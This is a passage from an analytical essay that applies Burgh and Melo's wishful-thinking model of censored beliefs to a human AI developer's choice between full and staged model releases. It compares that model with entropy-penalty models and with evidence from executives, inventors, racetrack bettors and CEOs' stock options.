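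A larger loss raises the α at which the developer's choice flips, but never above 3%. If the disaster were ten times as bad, at −3,000, the choice would flip at an α of 2.9% instead of 2.1%. At an α of 3%, she gives the disaster no probability, so its size drops out of the calculation. She would value the full release at 7.71 whether the loss was 300 or 300 million, while an unbiased developer would find it less attractive with every extra unit of harm.

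Burgh and Melo extend the model to people who are both optimistic and risk-averse, and find that risk aversion matters less as optimism grows. Suppose the developer dislikes losses so much that she counts −300 as −600. She then prefers the full release only once α reaches 2.6%. At 3% or above, her dislike of losses has no effect because she doesn't expect a disaster.

Real decisions don't switch so cleanly at a threshold. Burgh and Melo allow for this by adding a random term to the value of each option, for influences an observer cannot see. With the common logit form and a scale of one unit, the chance that she picks the full release over the staged one is 0.2% at α = 0, 3% at α = 1%, 39% at α = 2% and 94% at α = 3%. The scale is arbitrary, so the exact percentages mean little, but researchers can test whether the chance rises with α. If an event makes people more optimistic without changing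 the odds, they should take the riskier of two such options more often.

### One quantile, or everything above it?

Economists have also studied people who judge a gamble by a single quantile, such as its median, and ignore how far outcomes lie above it. Burgh and Melo use Royset's pair of decisions to show how such people differ from their wishful thinker, who also considers how good the outcomes above the quantile are. The wishful thinker prefers the decision with outcomes between −1 and 1 to the one with outcomes between −5/3 and 1/3. The decisions' 80% quantiles are 0.106 and 0.122 respectively, so someone who maximises that quantile chooses the second.

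The gap between the two rules is much wider for the full release. Its quantile is −300 up to a level of 3%, +4 from there up to 90%, and +40 above that. A developer who maximised a quantile would therefore prefer the staged release at every level up to 90%. One who maximised the upper superquantile would switch to the full release at 2.1%, so a model of optimism based on quantiles would predict far more restraint.

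Burgh and Melo apply their rule to a firm deciding whether to enter a market. Entering costs k and brings an uncertain profit that averages zero, while staying out yields nothing, so an unbiased firm never enters. A wishful firm enters if the upper superquantile of the profit exceeds k. Suppose the profit is +9 with probability 10% and −1 with probability 90%, and entry costs 0.5. The upper superquantile is α/(1−α) until α reaches 90%, so the firm enters once α passes one third. At that point it believes its chance of success is 15% instead of 10%.

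If firms differ only in their optimism, those in such a market have the highest α, so their average α will overstate how optimistic firms are in general. The release example requires far less optimism than this one because so much of its risk comes from a single very large loss. Removing one percentage point of probability from the −300 outcome improves the total by 3, whereas removing one point from the −1 outcome improves it by 0.01.

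Burgh and Melo also work out the entry rule for a Pareto distribution, a standard shape for gains with a long upper tail, but their formula inverts one factor. It multiplies the quantile by (β−1)/β, where β is larger for thinner tails, which would make the average of the best outcomes lower than the worst of them. The correct factor is β/(β−1). This error doesn't affect the general rule.

### Working backwards from a stated belief

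If p is the prior probability of the worst outcome, a wishful thinker believes its probability is

p′ = max(0, (p − α)/(1 − α))

When her stated belief p′ is above zero, an observer can turn this around to find her degree of optimism:

α = (p − p′)/(1 − p′)

Someone who puts a 3% risk at 1% has an α of about 2%. If she puts it at zero, the observer learns only that α is at least 3%. The inferred α also depends on the prior. The same stated belief of 1% implies an α of about 9% if the evidence warrants 10%, and no bias at all if the evidence warrants 1%.

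This is a serious problem for a risk on which experts disagree. Burgh and Melo give their decision-maker a single prior, so she has to combine expert opinions before she starts. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, study decisions with several candidate probability models. For measures such as CVaR, valuing an option under each model and averaging the results generally gives a different answer from averaging the models first and then valuing the option.

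Whether a developer averages expert estimates before or after censoring the worst outcomes can change her release decision. Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance of −300 at 1% and 5%, the ratio of the other outcomes stays the same, and α is 3%. If she averages the experts first, she gets a 3% risk, censors all of it, and values the full release at 7.71, above the 5 she assigns to the staged release. If she takes them one at a time, she censors all of the first expert's 1% but only part of the second expert's 5%, and the full release's average value falls to 4.58. She then chooses the staged release, though her degree of optimism is the same. To predict her choice, an outsider who knew her stated belief and both experts' estimates would still need to know how she combined them.

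Stated beliefs can also test the model, because one α has to fit all of a person's beliefs about a given gamble. If a developer puts the 3% chance of disaster at 1%, the model predicts that she will raise the 10% chance of +40 only to 10.2%. Under the lopsided limit, the α that lets her erase a 3% disaster lets her raise a 10% chance of success only to 10.3%, and doubling that chance to 20% would take an α of 50%. Slight optimism should therefore show up as neglect of rare disasters, with hardly any exaggeration of success. The 2014 experiment with abstract shapes found the reverse, as optimists overestimated uncertain rewards and showed no similar effect for losses.

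The limit also implies that a small bias about common events comes with a proportionally much larger one about rare events. Someone who shades a 50% risk down to 48% has an α of 3.8%. With that α, she would ignore a 3% risk of disaster completely and cut a 5% risk to 1.2%. But Harris and colleagues found no optimism about the 5% risk of a contaminated hospital bed. The model could still fit this result if α is close to zero when the evidence is clear, as it was on their grid, and larger when it is ambiguous. That seems plausible given the experiments with hard-to-read charts and patterns. But α would then not be a fixed trait of a person, so nobody could measure it in a laboratory task and apply the result to a decision about releasing an AI model.

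The model fits two other findings better. Larger bonuses for accuracy did little to reduce wishful thinking, as expected if people face a fixed limit on how far they can distort their beliefs, rather than a penalty that rises gradually. There is also little evidence that the bias grows with the size of the harm, which is consistent with the model because its censored beliefs depend on how outcomes rank, not on how large they are.

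### Could someone with accurate beliefs make the same choices?

If so, a risky release would be poor evidence of a false belief. When Burgh and Melo concede that choices alone cannot separate their wishful thinker from an expected-utility maximiser, they rely on a proof from their companion paper, *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2024), which replaces the original utility function with a new one. For censored beliefs, the new utility of an outcome is

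λ + max(u − λ, 0)/(1 − α)

where λ is the α-quantile of the action in question. The mean of this new utility under the true odds equals the value that the wishful thinker assigns.

The algebra is correct, but λ, and therefore the utility function, changes from one action to the next. At α = 2%, an outcome of +4 has a utility of 10.2 in the full release but 4 if it is certain. In the staged release, −20 and +5 both have a utility of 5. Economists normally assume that an expected-utility maximiser assigns each outcome the same utility in every gamble. If utilities can change with each gamble, almost any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility.

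Two choices are enough to tell the models apart when the odds are known. Suppose a developer with an α of 3% values the full release at 7.71 and the staged release at 5, so she prefers the full release. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a rival company causes a disaster, and that the outcome is then −300 whatever she does. Otherwise her options play out as before. If she forms her belief about the whole situation, including the rival, she values the full release at −23.1 and the staged release at −17.2, so she switches to the staged release.

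An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function could not switch, because the rival's disaster adds the same amount to the value of both options and multiplies the rest of each by 0.9, so their order stays the same. The wishful thinker switches because the worst 3% of possible outcomes, which she ignores, now falls entirely within the rival's 10%. She therefore no longer plays down the danger from her own release, and she ranks her options as an unbiased person would. This prediction is strange and might well fail, but it shows that choice data can do more than Burgh and Melo suppose.

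Reversals of this kind resemble the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, in which adding the same chance of the same outcome to two gambles changes which one people prefer. Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025) explain in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* that rank-dependent utility, unlike expected utility, allows such choices. In a rank-dependent theory, the weight a person gives to an outcome depends on its probability and on where it ranks among the other outcomes. Yaari's dual theory of 1987, the simplest version, leaves the outcomes as they are and represents the person's attitude to risk entirely through the weights.

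A person with the right Yaari weights would make the same choices as the wishful thinker between all gambles with known odds, including the switch caused by the rival. *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) gives the calculation for a finite list of outcomes. The outcomes are ranked from worst to best, a weighting function h is applied to their cumulative probabilities, and the successive differences are the weights. For this person, h(P) is max(0, (P − α)/(1 − α)), with α at 2%. For the full release, the cumulative probabilities are 3%, 90% and 100%, and h turns them into 1.0%, 89.8% and 100%. The weights are therefore 1.0% on −300, 88.8% on +4 and 10.2% on +40. These match the probabilities in the censored belief, but this person knows that the risk of disaster is 3% and gives bad outcomes less weight when she decides.

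Jin and colleagues and Van Oosten and Wang both write the risk manager's CVaR as a rank-dependent rule that applies the function min(x/(1−α), 1) to the probability of losing more than a given amount. The same function produces the wishful thinker's valuation when it is applied to the probability of gaining more than a given amount. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) cites Yaari's theorem that a weighting function makes a person strongly averse to risk if it is convex (curves upwards). The function here is concave, so the wishful thinker likes risk.

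The gambler with Yaari weights and the wishful thinker differ in what they believe. Asked how likely a disaster with a 3% probability is, the gambler would answer 3%, while a wishful thinker with an α of 2% would answer 1%. Burgh and Melo (2024) accept that combining data on choices and beliefs may show which model is right. More generally, Salonia (2025) notes in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* that it has been hard to derive testable predictions from theories in which beliefs affect well-being, or to use them to identify a person's beliefs and preferences at the same time.

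The model also assumes that the odds are known, which is generous for AI. A developer who chooses the full release might have a prior of 3% and an α above 2.1%. She might instead have no bias and a sincere prior below about 1%, or a prior of 3% and a preference for long shots. An outsider who sees only the release cannot rule out any of these explanations.

### Different beliefs about the same danger

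The decision-maker adopts a separate belief for each action, so her beliefs can contradict one another. An example in Burgh and Melo's 2024 paper has two equally likely states and three actions. The first action pays 4 in the first state and nothing in the second, the second pays the reverse, and the third pays 3 in either state, which makes it the best choice on average. With the paper's cost function, the wishful thinker values all three at 3 and is indifferent between them. Yet she would be certain of the first state if she took the first action, and of the second state if she took the second. Censored beliefs produce the same tie when α is one third, but the beliefs are milder: she would give the first state a 75% chance if she took the first action and a 25% chance if she took the second.

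Burgh and Melo liken this to workers who handle hazardous chemicals and underestimate the danger, but might judge it differently in another job. For an AI developer, the fact that matters to both choices might be whether a new model has a dangerous flaw. If she releases the model, she wants the flaw to be absent, and with an α of 3% she can lower her estimate of its probability from 3% to zero. If she instead spends six months on safeguards that help only if the flaw exists, she would prefer the flaw to be real, but could raise her estimate only to 3.1%. That difference of about three percentage points is enough to make the safeguards look pointless when she believes the flaw is absent.

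An interviewer who asked her about the risk after the decision would find her reasons consistent, and only her estimate of the flaw's probability would be wrong. If one belief covers all the states that matter, the action she chose is the best available under the belief that goes with it. Any action that did better under that belief would have scored higher, and she would have chosen it instead.

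A researcher would have a better chance of catching the change by asking the developer for her estimate at different times. A wishful developer who is leaning towards holding the model back has no motive to distort the probability of the flaw, because holding back gives her 0 whether or not the flaw exists. Her estimate should fall when she commits to a release and return to the prior if she cancels it, even if no new test results arrive in between. A developer who releases because she likes long shots would give the same estimate throughout.

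## Does the model predict skewed, high-variance deployment choices?

Burgh and Melo conclude that wishful thinkers like risk and positive skewness. A full release with a small chance of disaster is negatively skewed, but the model still predicts that an optimistic developer will choose it, and she needs far less optimism to do so than to choose a long shot. When two options have the same mean and variance, slight optimism can make her prefer the one with negative skewness.

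### A small chance of disaster and a small chance of a jackpot

Suppose the developer has a fourth option, a long shot that yields +100 with probability 2% and +1 with probability 98%. It cannot do any harm. Its mean is 2.98, its standard deviation is 13.9 and its skewness is +6.9. With censored beliefs, she values it at

1 + 1.98/(1 − α)

for any α up to 98%. She values the staged release at 5 once α reaches 1%, so she prefers the long shot only when α exceeds 50.5%. An α of 2.1% was enough to make her prefer the full release, but the long shot becomes attractive only if she roughly doubles its 2% chance of success, which takes an α of about one half.

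A little optimism makes the long shot less appealing relative to the staged release. An unbiased developer would choose the long shot if its prize were above 188.5. With an α of 3%, she would want a prize above 195, because she now ignores the staged release's 1% risk and has barely raised her estimate of the jackpot's chance. For optimism to favour one option over another at every α, Burgh and Melo's condition requires that option's average excess over its own α-quantile to be at least as large as the other's throughout. The long shot fails this condition because, below an α of 1%, its excess is 1.98, compared with 24.75 for the staged release.

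Comparing the long shot with its mirror image isolates the effect of skewness. The mirror image yields −94.04 with probability 2% and +4.96 with probability 98%, which gives it the same mean and variance but a skewness of −6.9. At an α of 2%, she values the long shot at 3.02 and the mirror image at 4.96. She values them equally at an α of 50% and prefers the long shot only above that.

The tie at one half holds for any gamble and its mirror image. The better half of a gamble's outcomes averages as far above the mean as the worse half averages below it, so mirroring the gamble leaves the average of its better half unchanged. When there are only two outcomes and one is rarer, a wishful thinker with an α below one half always prefers the version in which the rare outcome is bad. Anyone who judges AI developers' optimism by whether they favor long shots could therefore miss the slight optimism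 that leads to a full release.

### How the full release looks to an optimist

The table shows how the full release looks under the developer's own beliefs.

| Degree of optimism (α) | Believed standard deviation | Believed skewness | Believed average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6 | −5.1 | −178.4 |
| 1% | 44.6 | −6.2 | −118.8 |
| 2% | 32.8 | −8.1 | −58.0 |
| 3% | 10.9 | +2.6 | 4 |

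At first, optimism makes the believed skewness more negative, because a disaster of the same size skews the distribution more when it is rarer. The skewness turns positive just before α reaches 3%, when she puts the chance of disaster at about 0.01%. At an α of 3%, she sees a gamble whose worst outcome is +4, with about a one in ten chance of +40.

She switches to the full release at an α of 2.1%, well before the skewness she perceives changes sign. At that point, she still believes the skewness is about −8. Between 2.1% and 3%, she accepts that a disaster could happen but thinks the risk is small enough to take. From 3% upwards, she would describe the same release as having a pleasant upside and no real downside. A researcher who took her beliefs at face value would call her a skewness-seeker, although under the prior she has chosen an option with a long tail of losses.

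### Risk limits and wishful beliefs

Companies can try to guard against this with a formal risk limit. Suppose a developer's rule forbids any release whose worst 5% of outcomes average below −100. Under the prior, that average is −178.4 for the full release, so it fails. But if the people who supply the probabilities have an α of 2%, the calculated average is −58.0 and the release passes. At an α of 3%, the average is +4.

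The calculation goes wrong because it averages the wrong part of the distribution. With censored beliefs, the worst share s of believed outcomes is the part of the prior between α and α + s(1 − α). For an α of 3% and a 5% share, this runs from 3% to 7.85%, which leaves out the disaster in the worst 3%. Downside CVaR then ignores the most extreme losses, as value-at-risk does.

A stricter limit doesn't help once α reaches 3%, because no share of the believed outcomes averages less than +4. A safety factor doesn't help either. Royset's Ms. Ambiguous can multiply probabilities by up to 20, but this has no effect on a probability of zero. A limit on the harm in any scenario that staff can describe, whatever probability they give it, would still rule out the full release. The original 5% rule would also rule it out if the probabilities came from people with no stake in the launch and no wish for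 it to go ahead.

### Bell curves and heavy tails

Burgh and Melo also work out the case in which an option's outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An option with mean μ and standard deviation σ is then worth

μ + σ × φ(z)/(1 − α)

to a wishful thinker, where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The multiplier on σ is always positive, so she likes variance even though a bell curve has no skewness at all. Their online appendix gives formulas of the same general form for two other symmetric shapes, the logistic and Student's t.

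This preference for variance is weak, though, when optimism is slight. Each unit of standard deviation adds only 0.07 to an option's value at an α of 3%, compared with 0.80 at an α of 50%. If the outcomes of both releases were normally distributed with the same means and standard deviations as before, she would prefer the full release only above an α of about 5.8%, compared with 2.1% in the original example.

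When gambles differ in the shape of their distributions, variance alone doesn't reliably predict which one she will choose. A gamble that yields −47 with probability 2% and +4 with probability 98% has the same mean as the long shot and about half its standard deviation. At an α of 2%, she values this lower-variance gamble at 4 and the long shot at 3.02.

Burgh and Melo's case for positive skewness rests on the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^β. Here m is the smallest possible outcome, and a lower β means a heavier upper tail. The θ-quantile is m(1 − θ)^(−1/β). Averaging the quantiles from α to 1 gives

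upper superquantile = β/(β − 1) × α-quantile

provided β is above 1. The January 2025 text inverts this factor. With m = 1, β = 2 and α = 0.75, the quantile is 2, so the best quarter of outcomes all lie above 2. They average 4, but the printed formula gives 1, which is the lowest outcome possible. The online appendix uses the correct factor for a generalised version of the distribution, although the constant it adds is wrong. The paper also appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 2025, and anyone who works from that version should check the formula there.

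The correction changes how to read β. A high β makes extreme profits rarer, whereas Burgh and Melo associate it with long, thin tails and a slim chance of extremely high profits. In the example, raising β from 2 to 4 lowers the correct upper superquantile from 4 to 1.89, but the printed formula gives a slight rise, from 1 to 1.06. So optimistic firms favour a long upper tail, as Burgh and Melo argue, but a low β produces that tail.

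The inverted factor also makes the cutoff in the paper's market-entry rule four times too high when β is 2. Separately, the rule assumes that profits before the entry cost average zero, but Pareto outcomes are always positive. Subtracting the mean, which is 2 in the example, fixes this. An unbiased firm then expects zero profit before the entry cost, while a firm with an α of 0.75 expects 2 and enters if the cost is below 2.

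The Pareto case concerns gains, but the harm from a catastrophe could have a heavy tail too. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with m = 1 and β = 1. Their mean is infinite, so an unbiased developer who cares about the mean would refuse any release with this risk, however large the finite benefit. A developer who ignores the worst 1% of losses expects a loss of 4.65, and one who ignores only the worst 0.1% expects 6.9. When most of the expected harm lies far out in the tail, a very small degree of optimism therefore removes it from the developer's estimate.

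### Other models of wishful belief

Some of these predictions depend on the unusual limit that Burgh and Melo place on beliefs. Caplin and Leahy use a gradual penalty based on relative entropy. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the believed and prior probabilities, and it measures how easily evidence would expose the belief as wrong. With δ as the weight on the penalty, the wishful thinker multiplies each prior probability by e^(u/δ), where u is the utility of that outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. She values an option at

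δ × ln E[e^(u/δ)]

with the mean taken under the prior. A smaller δ means more optimism.

In their 2024 companion paper, Burgh and Melo also consider a chi-squared penalty, which sums the squared changes in probability, each divided by the prior probability. The value of an option is then its mean plus its variance divided by 4δ. This formula holds only if δ is more than half the gap between the mean and the worst outcome. For the full release, that threshold is about 149. At a δ of 100, the formula would give the disaster a probability of −1.5%, so the table sets that probability to zero and recalculates the value.

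| | Censored beliefs (α = 3%) | Relative entropy (δ = 100) | Chi-squared (δ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of −300 (prior: 3%) | 0 | 0.14% | 0 |
| Believed chance of +40 (prior: 10%) | 10.3% | 14.1% | 11.9% |
| Value of full release | 7.71 | 5.47 | 4.91 |
| Value of full release if the disaster were −600 | 7.71 | 5.33 | 4.91 |
| Value of staged release | 5 | 4.78 | 4.77 |
| Value of long shot | 3.04 | 4.33 | 3.46 |
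| Value of long shot's mirror image | 4.96 | 3.70 | 3.46 |

All three developers choose the full release, even when the harm doubles. The developer modeled with relative entropy never rules out the disaster, but the probability she assigns to it falls faster than the loss grows. When the loss doubles to −600, that probability drops from 0.14% to 0.007%, so the disaster lowers her expected outcome by less than before. She never values the full release at less than 5.32, however large the loss.

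A result in Burgh and Melo's 2024 paper explains this insensitivity. A small change in an outcome's utility changes the option's value by that amount times the outcome's believed probability. One more unit of harm in the disaster should lower the value of the full release by 0.03. It lowers the value by only 0.0014 with the relative entropy penalty, and it has no effect with the other two penalties at these settings.

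The models disagree about skewness. The entropy thinker prefers the long shot to its mirror image at every δ, since her valuation is approximately

mean + variance/(2δ) + third central moment/(6δ²)

and the third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, has the same sign as the skewness. The chi-squared thinker cares only about mean and variance while her formula holds, so she is indifferent between them. The censored thinker prefers the mirror image unless α is above one half. Burgh and Melo present the link to positive skewness as an advance over earlier models, including Caplin and Leahy's, but for small biases it is the entropy thinker who reliably likes it. An experimenter could use a pair of gambles like this to tell the models apart.

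Relative entropy also narrows the gap between the optimism needed to ignore disasters and the optimism needed to gamble on a breakthrough. The entropy thinker prefers the full release to the staged one once δ falls below about 124, and the long shot to the staged one below about 81. If 1/δ measures her optimism, the long shot requires about one and a half times as much as the full release. With censored beliefs, it requires an α about 24 times as large. A developer with entropy beliefs who ignored disasters would therefore often overrate breakthroughs too.

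With a gradual penalty, a developer's choice can conflict with her beliefs. The chi-squared thinker considers a disaster impossible once δ falls below about 149, but she chooses the full release only below about 104. Between those values, she believes the full release is safer than the staged one and better on average, yet she picks the staged release because the penalty for holding that belief counts against the full release. A censored thinker's choice always fits her stated beliefs.

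The size of the distortion also matters for risk limits. Under the entropy thinker's beliefs, the worst 5% of outcomes from the full release average −4.6, which would pass most limits. But the worst 0.1% still average −300, so a risk committee that looked far enough into the tail would find the disaster. Under censored beliefs with an α of 3%, the committee would not find the disaster however far it looked.

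In the models so far, a developer chooses an action knowing that it will bring a pleasant belief. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, instead makes beliefs depend on what a person already stands to gain or lose. His optimism parameter ψ has the same role as 1/δ, so a developer already committed to the full release, with a ψ of 0.01, also puts the chance of disaster at 0.14%. There is no penalty, and she expects an outcome of 8.7. In Kovach's (2020) *Twisting the truth*, people similarly overweight the states in which the option they already hold has a higher payoff.

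A developer's default plan therefore matters in these two models. If she plans to hold the model back, she has no reason to distort her beliefs, so she compares the true means and chooses the staged release. If she already plans a full release, she sees little reason to cancel it. Wishful thinking of this kind would make a bad launch harder to stop, but it wouldn't lead anyone to propose one. Caplin and Leahy cite a 1968 study in which people at a racetrack rated their horse's chances higher after betting than others did while waiting to bet. This result fits their account, but it also fits models in which each choice brings its own belief.

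Caplin and Leahy suggest that a naive person, who does not foresee how her choices will change her beliefs, could move from a small gamble to a large one because accepting the small one makes her more optimistic and the large one more attractive. A staged release could lead to a full release in the same way, but the effect in the example is too small. With a δ of 100, committing to the staged release multiplies the odds she assigns to its bad outcome by 0.78. Even if the same factor applied to the 3% disaster, she would put its chance at about 2.4% and reject the full release.

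*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people as weighing the pleasure of a belief against the harm from acting on it, with the harm calculated from the true probabilities. Suppose the developer spends one period anticipating the outcome and one period living with it, and weights the two equally. If she convinces herself that the full release will certainly yield +40, her total is 40 − 1.52 = 38.48. The most she can get from the staged release is 5 + 4.75 = 9.75, so she adopts the false belief and chooses the full release.

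In this model, a large enough disaster always makes her cautious again. Once the loss exceeds about 1,258, the real harm outweighs the pleasure of anticipation, and she returns to the staged release. But she must bear the loss or care about it, and harm to strangers she ignored would not correct her beliefs.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, investors prefer positively skewed assets. A small bias increases their pleasure in proportion to its size, while the resulting mistake does much less harm, because a portfolio close to the best one performs almost as well. Brunnermeier, Gollier and Parker (2007) extend this to market prices in *Optimal Beliefs, Asset Prices, and the Preference for Skewed Returns*. Claims that pay only in an unlikely state are cheap, so an investor can be optimistic about that state without giving up much consumption in the others. Investors therefore put too much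 into the most skewed securities, which can then have lower average returns.

This argument applies less well to AI releases. An investor can limit the loss from a delusion by buying only a little of the asset. A developer with three options loses nothing from her bias until it changes her choice from the staged release to the full one, and then she loses 6.27 on average.

All of these models predict that a developer who wants a release to go well will consider a disaster less likely than the evidence warrants. They also predict that she cannot overvalue an option with a certain outcome, such as withholding the release, with a payoff of 0, because there is no better outcome for her to expect. The three models with a penalty for distorted beliefs make the stronger prediction that adding a fair gamble to an option, which spreads out its outcomes without changing their mean, never makes a wishful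 thinker value it less.

Caution can be the uncertain option too. Caplin and Leahy give the example of a task that costs 1 to do now and either 1/2 or 2 to do later, with equal probability, for an average of 1.25. With a δ of 1, a wishful thinker believes that the lower cost has an 82% chance and expects a cost of 0.77, so she delays. She only slightly prefers to delay, because it costs her 0.99 once the penalty for her belief is included. An AI developer who is hopeful about how soon better safeguards will be ready could hold a model back for the same reason.

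## Does optimism explain skewed gambles taken by people and firms?

People often choose gambles that offer a small chance of a very large gain, even when a safer option pays more on average. Optimism probably explains part of this. But most researchers have observed people's choices, not their beliefs, and a taste for long shots or a general difficulty with small probabilities can lead to the same choices. Nearly all the evidence also concerns rare gains. The best evidence on rare losses comes from the homes that bankers bought before the 2008 financial crisis. It shows that people who work close to a danger can fail to act on it even with their own money at stake, but it doesn't show that wishful thinking was the reason.

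### Executives choosing between lotteries

Åstebro and colleagues designed a laboratory experiment to separate three explanations for why people take skewed gambles: love of risk, optimism and "likelihood insensitivity". They illustrate these with a choice between 22 for certain and a lottery that pays 50, 10 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 20. Someone who loves risk enough could take the lottery despite its lower average. An optimist may take it because she gives the good outcomes more weight. With weights of 43%, 32% and 25%, she values the lottery at 24.6. Someone with likelihood insensitivity gives too much weight to unlikely outcomes, good or bad. With weights of 41%, 17% and 41%, she values the lottery at 22.4.

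Optimism and likelihood insensitivity both make a rare jackpot attractive, but optimism leads people to give a rare disaster too little weight, while likelihood insensitivity leads them to give it too much. So a person who likes long shots may still be very cautious about catastrophes.

The participants were 148 students in Canada and 131 executives on courses run by HEC Paris, a French business school. They chose repeatedly between a safer lottery and a riskier one. The risky lotteries came in three versions with the same mean and variance but a skewness of 0, 1.69 or 2.67. With small prizes and no skewness, people chose the safe lottery 3.9 times out of ten. At the highest skewness, they chose it about 0.7 fewer times out of ten, a clear but modest effect.

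Åstebro and colleagues then fitted a model of decision-making to these choices. They found no love of risk in either group. The students showed likelihood insensitivity, and the executives showed optimism. Under the executives' estimated weights, a 10% chance of the best prize counts as 26%, and a 10% chance of the worst outcome counts as 7%. The executives were on average about 17 years older than the students, and the difference in optimism was no longer significant once the model allowed for age. The difference may therefore have little to do with being an executive.

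Larger prizes made people more cautious. When the researchers multiplied the prizes by 20, the executives' optimism was no longer statistically significant, and their estimated weight on a 10% chance of the best prize fell to about 17%. The drop in optimism could be due to chance. Even the "high" stakes were small for a business decision, since executives who played for them won about €69 on average.

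The experiment did not measure beliefs. Participants saw each lottery as ten bars of equal probability, so an executive could know that the chance of the best prize was 10% and still choose as if it were 26%. The researchers also added a dollar or a euro to every prize so that nobody could lose money.

If the executives' small-stakes weights also applied to losses, and we ignore their dislike of risk, they would value the full release at 6.3 and the staged release at 4.8 in the three-option example. They would still give the disaster a weight of 2.3%, not far below its true probability of 3%. They would choose the full release mainly because they overweight the 10% chance of +40. They would value the harmless long shot, with its 2% chance of +100, even more highly, at 11.6. Burgh and Melo's slightly optimistic decision-maker, by contrast, neglects the disaster and hardly exaggerates the chance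 of success.

### Inventors and racetrack bettors

Inventors risk their own time and money on inventions that are unlikely to make a profit. In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 Canadian inventions. Someone who had invested in all of them would have earned 11.4% a year before tax, more than the return on a risk-free investment but less than the long-run return on risky securities or early-stage venture capital. Only 75 of the inventions reached the market. Of those 75, six returned more than 1,400% but 60% lost money, so fewer than 3% of all the inventions made a profit.

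An inventor who knew these odds might go ahead for the small chance of a fortune, or because they enjoy inventing. Another might wrongly believe that their invention is much better than most. The paper's subtitle lists risk seeking, extreme optimism and a love of skewness as possible explanations, but financial returns alone cannot show which is right. To tell them apart, we would need a record of what the inventors thought their chances were before they started.

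Racetracks provide far more data. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, analysed all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses with odds of 100/1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for random bets and 5.5% for bets on the favourite. Bettors may accept these losses because they love risk or because they overestimate tiny chances. Either explanation can fit the prices of bets on the winner perfectly, so Snowberg and Wolfers turned to bets on several horses at once.

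One of these is the exacta, a bet on which horses will come first and second, in order. Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1. A winning $1 bet on A returns $5, so bettors treat A's chance of winning as 20%, and B's as 10% by the same reasoning. If A wins, B's chance of coming second is its 10% divided by the remaining 80%, or 12.5%. A bettor who carries the same misperceptions through each step will treat A followed by B as a 2.5% chance (20% × 12.5%), which corresponds to odds of 39/1. The same method gives 44/1 for B followed by A. Both results match the average odds in the data. A bettor who loved risk would accept shorter odds, because an exacta is a long shot.

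| Bet | Number of bets | Average pricing error if bettors misperceive odds | Average pricing error if bettors love risk | Bets for which misperception was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two horses, in order | 197,551 | 28.0% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| First two horses, in either order | 70,169 | 36.3% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| First three horses, in order | 137,756 | 57.4% | 100% | 71.1% |

Misperception predicts prices better than love of risk does for all three bets, but its errors are still large, and its advantage is small for bets on two horses in either order. The test also covers only bettors who misjudge the chances one horse at a time. A bettor who misjudged the combined chance in a single step would pay the same prices as a risk lover.

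Prices don't measure beliefs either, and Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that what they call misperception could be a preference for certain kinds of gamble. Even a mistaken belief need not be wishful, since people may have trouble telling a small chance from a tiny one. If so, they should overestimate rare disasters too. Snowberg and Wolfers do mention one theory closer to motivated reasoning, in which losing bettors blame unusual conditions and so learn too little from their losses.

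Burgh and Melo's censored beliefs explain the racetrack pattern poorly because they multiply every small chance of winning by the same factor. Suppose an even-money favourite returns 94.5 cents per dollar on average and a 100/1 outsider returns 39 cents. A wishful thinker prefers the outsider only if her α is above about 80%, at which point she is certain that the favourite would win if she backed it. Caplin and Leahy's relative entropy model can fit the pattern more easily because people in it inflate their chance of winning more when the prize is larger.

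### Chief executives and their stock options

Companies rarely record the odds their managers assign to outcomes, so Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, inferred chief executives' beliefs from their personal investments. Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. Chief executives cannot sell these options or protect themselves by betting against the shares, and their careers also depend on the company. A chief executive who dislikes risk should therefore use the options fairly soon after the share price has risen and put the money elsewhere.

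Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they persistently kept options longer than a benchmark suggested, held them until they expired (usually after ten years) or regularly bought more of their company's shares. They studied 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. On average, chief executives who held their options too long earned no significant extra return over the S&P 500, which counts against the idea that they held on because of good inside information.

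Investment at these executives' companies depended more on how much cash was available. Malmendier and Tate explain this with a model in which an overconfident chief executive overestimates what projects will earn and spends too much when the company has cash. If he has to issue shares to pay for a project, he cuts back, because he thinks investors undervalue the shares. The size of the gamble therefore depends on how the company is financed as well as on what its chief executive believes.

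Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, linked overconfidence to riskier projects and more innovation between 1993 and 2003. Companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents and citations for the same research spending. In a 2010 version of the paper, Hirshleifer and colleagues reported that these companies had more volatile returns and were more innovative only in innovative industries. The companies did not have lower sales, profitability or market value relative to their assets. If these chief executives were too optimistic, their optimism did not obviously harm their companies, although boards may also choose such people when a company has promising projects.

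Holding options could reflect something other than overconfidence. A chief executive who minds risk less than most would also keep them, and would earn no extra return either. Others may misunderstand when to exercise their options, feel loyal to the company or want to reassure investors. Bayat, in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*, followed chief executives from one company to another and rejects the measure because company and market conditions considerably influenced when they exercised their options. If Bayat is right, some of what looks like a chief executive's personality may come from the company's circumstances.

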